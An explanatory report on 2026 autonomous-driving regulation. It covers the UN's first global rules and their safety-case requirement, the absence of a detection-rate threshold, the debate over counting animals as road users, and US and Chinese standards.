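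In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They require manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. The draft technical regulation requires vehicles to detect and respond to relevant objects but sets no numerical performance requirement, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' list of later changes to the companion regulation, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), includes numbering, fallback requirements and data recording, but no detection rate.

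A required rate would also need a definition of which objects count. In May 2026, experts working on the UN rules discussed a proposal from Sentient Futures to include animals in the definition of "other road user". Some asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision. The draft already listed animal behaviours alongside those of pedestrians and cyclists. A separate proposal, published by GlobalAutoRegs as *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would name animals and children in the guidance as examples of safety-relevant objects.

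The United States has only voluntary federal guidance on automated driving systems, which NHTSA is updating, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Transport Topics reports in *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* that the agency also aims to complete competency standards for automated vehicles before the current presidential term ends. China published a mandatory standard for automated driving in July 2026, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.
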